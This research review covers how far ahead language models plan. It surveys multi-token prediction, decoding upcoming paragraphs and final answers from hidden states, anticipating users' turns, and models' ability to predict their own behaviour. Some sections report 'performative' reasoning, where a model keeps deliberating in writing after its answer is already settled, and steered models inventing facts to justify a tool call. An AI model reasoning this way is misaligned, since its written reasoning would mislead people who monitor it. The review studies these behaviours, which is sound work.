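The table's second row describes models trained by multi-token prediction. During training, separate output units predict several upcoming tokens from the same hidden state, so training directly pushes that state to contain information about all of them. In ordinary training, this pressure reaches an early state only through later positions that attend to it. Once trained, both kinds of model write one token at a time.

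Multi-token training made little difference to how far ahead the representations reached. On the artificial grammar, information about later tokens declined slightly more slowly. On long paths, the information was spread a little more evenly, and the model found the right path much more often. But on short paths, the multi-token model was no more accurate, and its ratio for the unused path was lower. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of training did not differ consistently.

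Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report clearer benefits. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, they found that multi-token training consistently outperformed next-token training on path finding; on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target; and on finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. They also analysed a simplified two-layer transformer on a graph with several arms, the kind of problem Bachmann and Nagarajan used to argue against teacher forcing. They proved that multi-token training leads this model to attend first to the goal and then trace the path backwards, which they attributed to a cleaner training signal.

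*Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025) examines whether training with multi-token prediction helps models combine connections they learned separately. A model may have learned that A leads to B and that B leads to C, but not that C can be reached from A. Standard transformers usually plan reliably only along paths that appeared in their training data.

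Better accuracy on these tasks doesn't necessarily mean that a model represents steps further ahead. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' next-token models also carried information about the whole path, yet they often got long paths wrong. Multi-token training may mainly help a model learn a procedure that uses the goal.

The choice of training examples also affects whether a model discovers such a procedure. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) tests how many steps of a path models can work out in a single pass, before they write anything. Each model trains on problems of one fixed depth and is rewarded only if it gets every hidden step right, so it can't learn short paths first and build on them. In earlier work, models trained on a mix of shallow and deep problems learned to look many steps ahead, which suggests that the architecture was not what limited the models in *The Depth Ceiling*.

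### The next paragraph

In *Extracting Paragraphs from LLM Token Activations* (2024), Pochinkov, Benoit and colleagues reported that the hidden states at a paragraph break contain a good deal of information about the next paragraph. When they copied these states into another context, the model wrote about the subject of the paragraph that had followed the break in the original text.

In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) measured how much information about the next paragraph a model's hidden states contain at a paragraph break. They had Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, write up to a million texts and saved its hidden states at the paragraph breaks. They then tried to recover the paragraph after each break in two ways. In the first, they gave a copy of the model a prompt containing only a paragraph break, replaced the hidden states at that break with the saved ones, and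 let the model write. In the second, they trained a linear map from the saved states to the vectors of SONAR, a separate system that converts text to vectors and back.

They compared the results with several baselines. The lowest was the text the model wrote after a blank prompt. The highest was a fresh continuation the model wrote from the full original text, which served as the upper limit because even the model would not write exactly the same paragraph twice. For the baselines in between, they gave the model a blank prompt followed by the first one, five or ten tokens of the true paragraph.

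To score similarity, they used another model to turn each text into a vector and measured how closely the vectors aligned, with a score of 1 meaning that they point in the same direction.

| Method | Mean similarity to the original paragraph |
|---|---|
| Blank prompt | 0.20 |
| Transplanted hidden states | 0.43 |
| First five tokens of the paragraph | 0.50 |
| Linear map to SONAR | 0.55 |
| Full original context | 0.82 |

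Pochinkov and colleagues therefore compare the information in the break to seeing about five tokens of the coming paragraph. This comparison is about the amount of information and doesn't mean the model looks five tokens ahead. Five tokens may also reveal very little. In an example from a blog post about the project, also called *ParaScopes*, they cover only the start of a heading, "Simple Recipe for an", and "Organic One-Pot Pumpkin Soup" comes later.

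A language model rated 76% of the linear map's paragraphs as at least related in subject to the original, against 43% for the transplanted states. But only 3% of the map's paragraphs shared details and supporting facts with the original, compared with 15% for the transplanted states and 79% for continuations from the full context.

The figures for subject matter are hard to interpret because most documents stay on one subject. If a text is about soup, a hidden state that represents "soup" will help a decoder reconstruct the next paragraph, even if it contains no information specific to that paragraph. The blank prompt does not control for this. A better baseline would be a different paragraph from the same document, which would show how much of the match is specific to the next paragraph.

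### The whole document

Pochinkov and colleagues also tried to recover an outline of the whole text from the hidden states at the end of the prompt. Another model summarised each finished text in a few bullet points, and they trained a linear map to predict that summary from the hidden states. The decoded outlines matched the real ones at least moderately in subject 54% of the time, but shared even minimal details only 24% of the time. The prompts gave a title and a vague list of topics, so the hidden states could have encoded the subject without any plan for the text. Pochinkov and colleagues call the results at this scale relatively weak.

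They then looked at when information about a new paragraph appears. They asked Gemma 2 9B to write two paragraphs on different topics, such as blockchain and then ancient Mayan architecture, and transplanted hidden states from the tokens around the break. Over 20 pairs of topics, text decoded from states just before the break had an average similarity of 0.12 to the second paragraph. The average was 0.48 for states at the break and 0.65 for states after it.

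The prompt had already named both topics, so the model could have represented the second one earlier. It apparently didn't need to, because it could attend to the request again at the paragraph break. The decoder may also have missed an earlier representation, since a model that receives a hidden state from the middle of a sentence tends to finish that sentence. With these caveats, the result suggests that the model prepares each paragraph when it reaches it.

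The paragraph break is only part of the explanation. When the researchers inserted a break earlier than the original one, the model sometimes started its second paragraph there, mostly when the two breaks were close together. When they were further apart, the model tended to write something else, and the results were noisy.

In the blog post, Pochinkov distinguishes explicit from implicit steering. A model steers explicitly if it represents what a later part of the text should be like and returns to that target after a disturbance. It steers implicitly if it follows well-learned steps from one state to the next and would end up elsewhere if disturbed. Pochinkov considers the evidence for explicit planning in the three-billion-parameter model weak, and thinks the results fit implicit steering better. This seems right, because the experiments show what a decoder can recover, while showing explicit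 steering would require testing what the model does after a disturbance.

### The final answer of a reasoning model

Reasoning models are usually trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before they answer. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) probed hidden states during this reasoning and found that they mainly support the next local step and contain little about the overall course of the reasoning. They might still contain a good deal of information about the final answer.

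Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, investigated how early the destination is available in two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, which mostly test recall, and from GPQA-Diamond, which require graduate-level science and several steps of reasoning. At each point in the chain of thought, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

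- A probe read the hidden states of all the reasoning so far. It learned which tokens to give most weight, since a linear probe on one token at a time did little better than chance.
- They cut off the reasoning and made the model answer at once.
- Another language model read the written reasoning and reported which answer it had reached, or that it had not yet reached one.

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the beginning, long before the reader could identify an answer. On GPQA, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning *performative* if the model keeps deliberating in writing without revealing that it is already confident. They measured this by comparing how fast the probe's accuracy and the reader's rose. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA, where a value near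 zero means they rose together. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the contrast between easy and hard questions was much weaker in that model.

In one performative case, the question was what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe predicted the final answer with over 90% confidence before the reasoning began. The model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same.

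The comparison exaggerates how much was hidden from the reader. Boppana and colleagues let the reader abstain so that it would not work out the answer from its own knowledge. A reader that used its own knowledge could probably have answered many of the MMLU questions immediately, and so predicted DeepSeek-R1's answers without access to its hidden states. The early probe shows that the answer was available, which is unsurprising when the model can answer the question from memory.

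Knowing when the rest of the reasoning won't change the answer is still useful. On MMLU, stopping DeepSeek-R1 when the probe's confidence reached 95% preserved 97% of its performance and saved 68% of the tokens. On GPQA, a threshold of 80% also preserved 97% of its performance and saved half of them.

### When more than one outcome is possible

An answer that researchers can decode early may be only the most likely of several. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) studied four open reasoning models on choices such as whether to refuse a request, follow an instruction hidden in a document or side with a user who was in the wrong. When they sampled ten responses to each prompt, between 23% and 88% of prompts led to both outcomes, depending on the model and the choice.

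To find out when a response settled on an outcome, researchers cut it off after each sentence and sampled ten new endings. In one case, the model went on to comply with a request 70% of the time if the response began "Okay, so I need to" and 40% if it began "Alright, so I need to".

Linear probes on the hidden states at the end of each sentence could estimate these probabilities, correctly predicting which outcome was more likely in 64% to 91% of cases. Probes trained only on finished answers did much worse when applied to earlier reasoning. Kortukov and colleagues infer that models represent what they are going to do separately from what they have already done. This is plausible, but reasoning and finished answers are also different kinds of text, and a probe trained on one may fail on the other for that reason alone.

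These results show that the outcome is often not fixed in advance, and that hidden states reflect how likely each outcome is. They don't show that a model represents two complete answers at once. A single representation of how objectionable a request seems could produce a 60% chance of refusal, with random sampling deciding each case. The unused paths in the graph experiment are better evidence that a model represents alternatives, because the researchers measured information about a specific second answer.

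### Plan, guess or belief

There are at least three ways to interpret an early answer. It may be a guess that the reasoning checks and can overturn. It may be a belief the model already holds firmly, so that the reasoning only justifies it. Or it may be a plan, in which case the representation of the answer shapes the reasoning steps so that they lead to that answer.

Some of the early answers are clearly guesses. Boppana and colleagues describe a question about the output of a line of Python code. DeepSeek-R1 first favoured the answer that was right for Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90%. At step 38, the model wrote that the question specified Python 3 and corrected itself, and the probe's prediction changed too. More generally, sudden realisations, reconsiderations and backtracking were less than half as common in responses where the probe was at least 90% confident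 throughout (0.020 per step compared with 0.045), so they seem to reflect real uncertainty. But shifts in the probe's prediction didn't consistently come before or after written changes of mind, so it isn't clear which caused the other.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, went further and changed the early representation. They studied whether two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, would call an external tool, such as a weather service, or respond without one. A linear probe could already separate the two cases before the first word of reasoning. Given a random case that ended in a call and a random case that did not, it scored the first higher over 90% of the time. The probe became less accurate about 5% of the way into the reasoning and recovered by the end.

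They then averaged the hidden states just before the reasoning, separately for each outcome, and used the difference between the averages as a steering vector. On 100 test prompts for each condition, the strongest steering reversed the decision in 11% to 79% of cases. A vector for an unrelated choice between true and false never reversed it.

The written reasoning often adapted to the new decision. When a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark" and the only available tool changed the volume, the model normally explained that it could not play the song. Under steering, it still wrote that the user wanted music, not a volume change, but it treated the volume tool as a way to play the song and set the volume to 100. Two language models classified the changes in reasoning on one benchmark. They agreed on 58 cases in which steering had caused Qwen3-4B to call a tool. They classified 53 of these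 as cases where the model had invented facts or intentions to support the call.

This looks like reasoning written to justify a decision. However, the researchers added the vector throughout the prompt and the response, not just before the reasoning began. Because the vector steered the model toward calling the tool the whole time, the experiment can't show that the original early representation alone would have determined what followed. A model that decided only at the end of its reasoning might also have called the tool under this steering.

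A cleaner test would change the hidden state only once, before the reasoning starts. If the early answer was a guess, the model should often reason its way back to its original answer. If it was a firm belief or a plan, the new answer should persist and the reasoning should support it. Researchers could also leave the hidden state unchanged and insert a strong argument for a different answer partway through the reasoning. The model should abandon a guess more readily than a firm belief.

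To separate a belief from a plan, researchers could ask the model to argue for an option it considers wrong. The model would need to represent both the answer it believes and the answer it will argue for. If changing the second representation changed which option the model argued for, but not its answer to a direct question, that representation would be a plan.

### What fixes the horizon

The task seems to matter most. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues used the same architecture and two kinds of training for both tasks, but their models carried information over a much larger part of the output in path finding than in the artificial grammar. Having to reach a goal constrains the first step of a path, whereas a sentence in the grammar can usually continue in many ways. A model can also have an answer early without looking ahead, because the question is easy, as on MMLU.

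Model size has a less regular effect. Of the Gemma 3 models that Ma and Rui tested on couplets, only the largest used the rhyme information at the line break. In the DeepSeek-R1 family, decoding the final answer to an MMLU question at the start of the reasoning was at chance level for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and much more accurate for the largest, 671-billion-parameter model. But the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models differed little, and Boppana and colleagues think the largest model may simply know more of the answers. The smaller models are also distilled from the largest, so they differ from it in training as well as size.

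In comparisons so far, training models to predict several tokens rather than one has had a modest effect on how far ahead their representations reach. Reinforcement learning could have a greater effect because it rewards the whole answer, but the experiments on reasoning models do not isolate its influence.

The results for paragraphs may be the most likely to change, because they come from models with three and nine billion parameters, writing texts in which the model could write each paragraph from little more than the prompt and the preceding text. A short detective story would be a harder test, because the opening has to contain a clue to an ending the model has not yet written.

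## Whether models anticipate later turns of a conversation

Unlike the author of a detective story, a chatbot writes only part of the text. It can influence the user's next message but not choose it. It might anticipate that message or its own reply to it, and training creates different incentives for each.

### What each stage of training rewards

Pretraining text contains interviews, plays and forum threads, and the model is trained to predict every speaker in them. The hidden states it computes for one person's message can help it predict the reply, because later tokens attend to them, and training on the reply can adjust how those states are computed. A base model should therefore have learned a good deal about how people respond to what they have just read.

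Chat fine-tuning usually scores only the assistant's words. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a study of openly available instruction data, uses a loss that amounts to

$$L=-\sum_{j} m_j\,\log p_\theta(t_j\mid t_{<j}),$$

where $m_j$ is 1 if token $t_j$ belongs to the assistant and 0 if it belongs to the user. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, call this the most common choice. For longer conversations, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes two versions, one that scores every assistant reply and one that scores only the last.

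This masking doesn't stop later replies from shaping earlier hidden states. If $A$ is the set of scored assistant positions, the training signal becomes

$$\sum_i\ \sum_{j\ge i,\ j\in A}\nabla_{\theta_i}\,\ell_j ,$$

so an error in the second reply can still adjust the computation in the first. But a forecast of the user's message is of little use for predicting the second reply, because the model sees the real message before it gets there. There is often no second reply anyway, since most of the examples in *How Far Can Camels Go?* contain a single exchange. A model could still learn to imitate replies whose writers had thought about what the user would ask next.

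Reinforcement learning could make forecasts of later turns more useful, but Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) point out in *CollabLLM* that it mostly rewards single replies. A clarifying question may look unhelpful if it is scored before the user answers it. Chat models might therefore keep some of what pretraining taught them about other speakers but have little practice using it to choose a reply.

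### Where the model is in a turn, and whom it is talking to

In an exploratory experiment, a researcher looked for a representation of turn-taking in a small Llama model with 16 layers. The researcher had the model write both sides of 50 conversations, each with five rounds of a user message and a reply, and assigned every token a phase $\phi$ that rose from 0 to 0.5 over the user's message and from 0.5 to 1 over the reply. A linear probe for $\phi$ and a probe for $\sin 2\pi\phi$ and $\cos 2\pi\phi$ did about equally well on hidden states from layers 7 to 13. Neither beat a simple average when the researcher shuffled the hidden states between positions. In a separate analysis, the hidden states traced a rough ellipse in each round along some pairs of directions.

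A steady advance combined with a rotation makes a helix:

$$h(\phi)\approx h_0+a\,\phi+b\cos 2\pi\phi+c\,\sin 2\pi\phi .$$

The researcher considered this the best of the shapes tested but did not rule out others. Llama models encode the position of each token by rotating vectors, which might produce a similar pattern without any representation of turns. The experiment also did not test whether changing the representation would make the model end its reply sooner.

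The phase of a token in a reply depends on the reply's final length, so the probes did predict something about the future. But a model can represent that the user's turn is about to start without representing what the user will say.

Information about the user slightly narrows the range of likely later turns. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained linear probes on Llama 2 Chat 13B to predict a user's age group, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They used synthetic conversations in which a language model played users with known attributes. One set of probes read the hidden state after an added sentence beginning "I think the age of this user is", with 94% to 98% accuracy at the best layers. The added sentence could have prompted the model to work out the attribute, but a second set of probes, which read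 the end of the user's last message without that sentence, still reached 91% to 96%.

The second set was also better for steering. For each attribute, Chen and colleagues wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, and generated answers while pushing the hidden states towards contrasting users, such as an adolescent and an older adult. GPT-4 then matched answers to the right user in 93% to 100% of cases, compared with about 50% for guessing. When a user asked about travel to Hawaii, the model normally offered direct and connecting flights, but when steered towards low socioeconomic status it claimed there were no direct flights.

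The model's representation of its user therefore affects its replies. In the terms used earlier, this effect is closer to a disposition than a plan. The model can adjust its tone to a retired teacher's age without anticipating the teacher's next message, and two retired teachers may respond to the same answer in completely different ways.

*Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (2026) gives a small example of a model anticipating the user's actual words. It applies the logit lens to a model that can listen and speak at the same time. After the user said "their", and just before they said "pros", the middle layers produced "own" and "pro". After "and", they produced "con" and "cons". The model anticipated only one word ahead, in a stock phrase and within the user's current turn.

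### Having the model write the user's next message

If chat models have learned what users tend to say, they should be able to write a user's message. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) measured how well several models predicted real users' messages to chatbots in two collections, WildChat and PRISM. They also trained models on the users' side of about 344,000 WildChat conversations. The table gives the models' perplexity (lower is better) when they had no description of the user's goal.

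| Version of Llama 3 8B | WildChat | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 98.29 | 89.98 |
| Chat | 26.19 | 40.25 |
| Base, then trained on users' messages | 5.60 | 14.92 |

The chat model did better than the base model, although masking might be expected to make it worse. But a base model with only one billion parameters scored 37.68 on WildChat, so the larger base model's result probably reflects its handling of the chat format more than its knowledge of people. Naous and colleagues trained both base and chat models on users' messages, and the base models ended up better. This fits the idea that assistant training moves a model away from the user's role.

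In *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026) used the same role reversal to test for what they call interaction awareness. They had 11 open chat models answer a question and then continue the conversation as the user. Another language model judged whether the new message was a genuine follow-up, meaning one that reacted to something specific in the conversation. On samples that people also labelled, its labels matched theirs 90.5% of the time.

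When the models always chose the most probable token, they rarely produced genuine follow-ups. In the Qwen3.5 family, accuracy on school mathematics rose from 41.6% in the smallest model to 96.8% in the largest, but the rate of genuine follow-ups to those problems never exceeded 1%. Across all test questions, the Qwen models usually repeated the original question, while OpenAI's gpt-oss models tended to repeat the assistant's answer. With random sampling, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model produced genuine follow-ups to 22% of the mathematics problems, so it could write them even though it rarely did when choosing the most probable token.

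Some models were sensitive to what the assistant had written. When Shekkizhar and colleagues cut off the ends of answers to mathematics problems, GLM-4.7's follow-up rate rose from 1% to 55%, and many of the follow-ups were requests for the assistant to finish. The change had no effect on the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model.

A low score is weak evidence that a model fails to anticipate users. A user who has received the right answer may have nothing to add, and a model trained mostly on single exchanges has learned that a user's message usually starts a new task. On real conversations about health and other subjects, the rates were higher, at 19% to 48%. A high score would not prove that the model anticipated the user's reaction while writing its reply, because it writes the user's message afterwards and may first consider the reaction then. Shekkizhar and colleagues stress that their test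 concerns what models write, and that the models' hidden states could contain more.

### Answering before the user has finished

A model that expected more information in the next message would have a reason to wait or ask a question. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested 15 models on tasks that a simulated user explained bit by bit. In one task, the user first asks how long it will take before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and mentions only later that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes.

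Over six kinds of task and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, the models scored 39% lower on average when they received an instruction in pieces over several turns than when they received it all at once. They kept about 95% of their original performance when they received all the pieces together in a list, so rewording was not the main cause of the drop. The models' best results fell by 16%, while the gap between their good and bad attempts at the same task more than doubled.

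Models scored lower when they answered early. In the programming and mathematics tasks, the average score was 30.9 when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. This happened even though models that answered early had more chances, since a correct attempt at any point ended the conversation successfully. Laban and colleagues suggest that a premature answer contains assumptions that the model later confuses with what the user asked for. The comparison shows only a correlation, though, and the problems that prompt early answers may differ from the others.

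*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the losses to a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, not to a lack of ability. Both explanations are compatible with the model representing the request as incomplete. The researchers had not told the models to expect more details, and a habit of answering at once could override that representation.

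*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested whether four models represent whether the user has provided enough information yet. A probe trained on conversations could detect this with a score of 0.925 to 0.935, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the proportion of the conversation that had passed predicted it almost as well, scoring within 0.02 of the probe, so the probe may have detected little more than how far along the conversation was. Probes trained on single requests failed when applied to conversations, typically classifying the request as complete one or two turns too early. Even a reliable probe of this kind would detect only that the present request is incomplete, not a forecast of how the user will complete it.

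### Rewarding a reply for what happens next

CollabLLM changes the reward so that a reply's later effects count. During training, a language model plays the user and continues the conversation after each candidate reply. The reply's score is the average value of the resulting conversations:

$$\mathrm{MR}(m_j)=\mathbb{E}_{f\sim P(\cdot\mid t_{1:j})}\big[R^*(t_{1:j}\cup f\mid g)\big].$$

Here $t_{1:j}$ is the conversation up to and including the reply $m_j$, $f$ is a simulated continuation and $g$ is the user's goal. The value $R^*$ combines task success with a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, and subtracts a penalty for length.

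Wu, Galley and colleagues applied this to Llama 3.1 8B. Their most interactive version solved 16.5% of difficult mathematics problems in simulated conversations, compared with 11.0% for the original model and 12.5% for the original model when instructed to ask questions. In document editing, rewards based on one to three simulated future turns worked better than rewards based on the reply alone, even when both used the same measures of success and engagement. In a study of 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, the trained model increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%.

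The trained model can no longer use a simulator, so it may have learned to forecast the user's response or simply to ask more questions. A test on unfamiliar material suggests that it at least partly learned to ask more questions. The model asked for clarification on 52.8% of ambiguous questions, up from 16.3% before training. But the share of unambiguous questions it answered directly fell from 90.4% to 72.3%, so it also asked more often when there was no need.

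The simulated user is another weakness, because language models trained as assistants are unusually cooperative when they play users. When Naous and colleagues replaced such a simulated user with a model trained on real users' messages, GPT-4o's success on programming and mathematics fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. Even if a model did learn to anticipate CollabLLM's simulated users, it might not anticipate real users well.

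Shekkizhar and colleagues provide more direct evidence that this training affects how a model represents users. They applied two versions of the CollabLLM method, supervised training on example conversations and reinforcement learning, to a two-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. They then tested whether it got better at writing the user's next message, which neither version rewarded. After questions that tested instruction following, the share of these messages that were genuine follow-ups rose from 1% to 48% with supervised training and to 10% with reinforcement learning. Supervised training also reduced accuracy in mathematics from 62.9% to 40.3%, while reinforcement learning raised it slightly.

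The method that imitates finished conversations had the larger effect. The model may have learned mainly that a conversation continues after a reply instead of starting again. This would improve its follow-ups without teaching it to use a forecast of later turns when choosing what to say.

### A direct test of anticipation

No published experiment seems to have tested whether changing a hidden state that represents a later turn changes the present reply. The dashboard study comes closest, but it changed the model's representation of the user, not of a later turn.

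A test could use requests that lack one necessary detail, such as the number of guests in a request for a party recipe. In half the conversations, the user has answered the assistant's earlier questions, and in the other half, the user has ignored them and repeated the request. A model that anticipates the next message should be more likely to ask how many guests are coming if the user has answered earlier questions, and more likely to assume a number if the user has ignored them.

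Researchers would first train a probe on the hidden state just before the reply, to predict whether the user will answer a question or ignore it. They should train it on some topics and test it on others, and compare it with a classifier that reads only the text. Such classifiers can be quite accurate. In *Hanging in the Balance* (2025), one predicted with 73% accuracy whether crisis-counselling conversations would succeed, without seeing their last three messages.

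The comparison should also be between conversations about the same request, because differences between requests can make a predictor's score misleading. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026), a predictor given only each task's failure rate scored up to 0.945 across all tasks, but exactly 0.5, or chance, at telling failed attempts from successful ones at the same task. A probe for the user's next message could likewise score highly by detecting topics on which users tend to be more talkative.

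The next step would be to patch the hidden states just before the reply, using states from a conversation with the other kind of user. To rule out topic information, the researchers would vary the topic of the donor conversation separately from the user's habit:

- If the topic is the same but the habit differs, the patch should change whether the model asks a question.
- If both the topic and the habit differ, it should have the same effect, and the reply should still be about the original request.
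- If only the topic differs, it should have no effect on whether the model asks.

Patching neighbouring tokens would show whether the effect is specific to one position. In the rhyme experiments, Ma and Rui found that replacing the hidden state at the comma just before the line break had almost no effect, even in the model where replacing the state at the line break did. As with other patches, a null result would be inconclusive, because the model could recover the user's habit from the earlier exchanges.

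Even a successful patch might have transferred only a tendency to ask questions. To check this, the researchers could supply the same reply in every case, ending with the question about guests, and have the model write the user's next message with the patch still in place. A tendency to ask would no longer matter, because the reply already contains the question. If the patch changed the predicted message from a number of guests to a repeated request, the hidden state would contain an expectation about the user as well as a preference about the reply.

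## Whether models can predict their own behaviour better than an observer can

Researchers can ask a model to predict its own next answer and then run the model to check. A correct prediction is weak evidence of a self-model, because anyone can predict some answers, such as a chatbot naming Paris as the capital of France. A better test compares the model with an observer, usually a second model trained on examples of the first model's behaviour. If the first model still predicts itself more accurately, it may have privileged access, which is knowledge of itself that an outsider could not get from its inputs and outputs.

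Let $M_1(s)$ be what the model does in situation $s$, and let $b$ be some property of that behaviour. If $\hat b_1$ is the model's prediction and $\hat b_2$ the observer's, the model's advantage is

$$A=\Pr\big[\hat b_1(s)=b(M_1(s))\big]-\Pr\big[\hat b_2(s)=b(M_1(s))\big].$$

A positive $A$ shows only that the model had some advantage over this particular observer. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) therefore set a stricter standard in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. They count a report as introspection only if the process behind it is more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. Without the limit on computation, an observer with a copy of the network could just run it.

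### A model and an observer with the same training

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict properties of their own answers. A typical question began "Suppose you were asked the following", gave a prompt, and asked for the second character of the model's answer. They also asked whether the answer would be an even number, or whether the model would choose the option that made more money. They asked for a property because a model could give the answer itself by ignoring the words "suppose you were asked". The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

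Before fine-tuning, the models did about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on the same kinds of property in new datasets. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. To create an observer, they trained a different model on the same number and mix of examples of the first model's behaviour.

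| Behaviour | Model predicting itself | Observer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, properties of short answers | 48.5% | GPT-4o, 31.8% |
| GPT-4o, properties of short answers | 49.4% | Llama 3.1 70B, 36.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, whether a hint or follow-up question sways it | 74.5% | GPT-4o, 76.5% |

On short answers, each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so one model being better at the task can't explain the result. More training data would probably not have closed the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. The older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of less than one percentage point in predicting itself.

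The trained models could also predict how often they would give different answers, although their training examples contained only the most likely one. For example, if a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict "a" as the second letter of its answer 70% of the time. On a task of this kind, training Llama on its own behaviour reduced the mean gap between its predicted and actual probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7. An observer trained on the same examples had a gap of 21.3.

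The advantage is not general. In the last row of the table, both models predicted fairly well when Llama would give in to a hint or a question such as "Are you sure?", but Llama was no better than GPT-4o at predicting this.

### General knowledge of how models behave

A model could predict its own behaviour using only general knowledge about language models. This is unlikely to explain the whole advantage that Binder and colleagues found, since the observer had the same general knowledge and also a record of the model's behaviour. But GPT-4o and Llama differ in their training data and design, and an observer that closely resembled the model might have done much better.

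Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, looked for an advantage that remained when the observer was almost identical. They tested 21 open models, including versions of OLMo-2 that differed only in the random numbers at the start of training. For pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, they measured which one each model found more probable:

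$$\Delta\text{Direct}=\log P(S_1)-\log P(S_2).$$

They also asked each model which sentence was better English, or whether a sentence was acceptable, and calculated a similar score, $\Delta\text{Meta}$, from the probabilities of its possible replies. If model A has privileged access, its replies should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a nearly identical model, B.

The correlation between a model's replies and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25, and it was not significantly higher than the correlation with a nearly identical model's probabilities. Across all pairs, one model's replies matched the other's probabilities better when the models were more similar, but there was no extra benefit when the two were the same model. The result was the same when the researchers asked which of two words better continued a text, even for random sequences of words that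 had no correct continuation.

This contradicts the result for short answers less directly than it might seem, because a model asked which sentence is better English has no reason to consult its own probabilities, and because Song and colleagues did not train the models to predict themselves. Their more important contribution is the use of a near-twin for comparison. Repeating the cross-prediction experiment with a near-twin would show how much of Llama's 17-point advantage over GPT-4o came from the difference between the two models.

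A model can also appear to know about itself when it is only applying general knowledge to its own text. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) discusses a Gemini model that wrote a sentence about elephants and then correctly judged whether its temperature setting was high or low. Temperature controls how randomly the software picks tokens. The paper calls this introspection in a "lightweight" sense, because the setting influenced the text and the text led to a correct report. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song and colleagues compare this with a person who reads a thermometer and reports having a fever.

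They repeated the experiment with four GPT and Gemini models. The models nearly always classified their temperature as high after a request for a "crazy" sentence and as low after a request for a factual one, whatever the real setting. The models were no better at judging their own temperature than that of other models, and no better than chance at either. However, the software applies the temperature after the network has calculated its scores, so the network never receives the setting. It could detect a high temperature only from how often the software had picked tokens with low scores.

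*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) found a similar problem in experiments where models learned, from examples in the prompt, to predict labels calculated from their own hidden states. Classifiers that saw only the vectors for the input words, before any layer had processed them, predicted the labels as well as the models did. When Singh and colleagues used labels unrelated to the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the most common label. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by asking about a model's arbitrary preferences, which general knowledge would not reveal, and reports that models have privileged access to them.

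### Learned descriptions of oneself

A model may also repeat descriptions of itself that it learned in training. For example, if developers have often described it as cautious, it could correctly predict a cautious answer without examining its present state.

Binder and colleagues tested this by training GPT-4o to predict its own behaviour and then changing that behaviour. To change it, they fine-tuned the model on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without asking it any questions about itself. On new prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that relied on stored facts about its old answers should have shown the opposite pattern. The predictions were still wrong most of the time, so the update was only partial.

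Models can also describe habits that nobody described to them. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to make risky choices, then asked them to describe their approach to choosing between lotteries. According to a summary in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025), the models gave descriptions such as "risk-seeking". Other models that had learned to write insecure code described their code as insecure.

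The grammar study by Song and colleagues suggests a simpler explanation for such results. Ordinary training text may already link insecure code with statements about insecure code, so training a model to write the code could also make it more likely to produce the statements. This explanation works less well for an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, who trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make decisions using randomly chosen weights for the features of each option. The models could then report these weights fairly accurately. Because the weights were random, earlier training text could not have linked them to a description of them.

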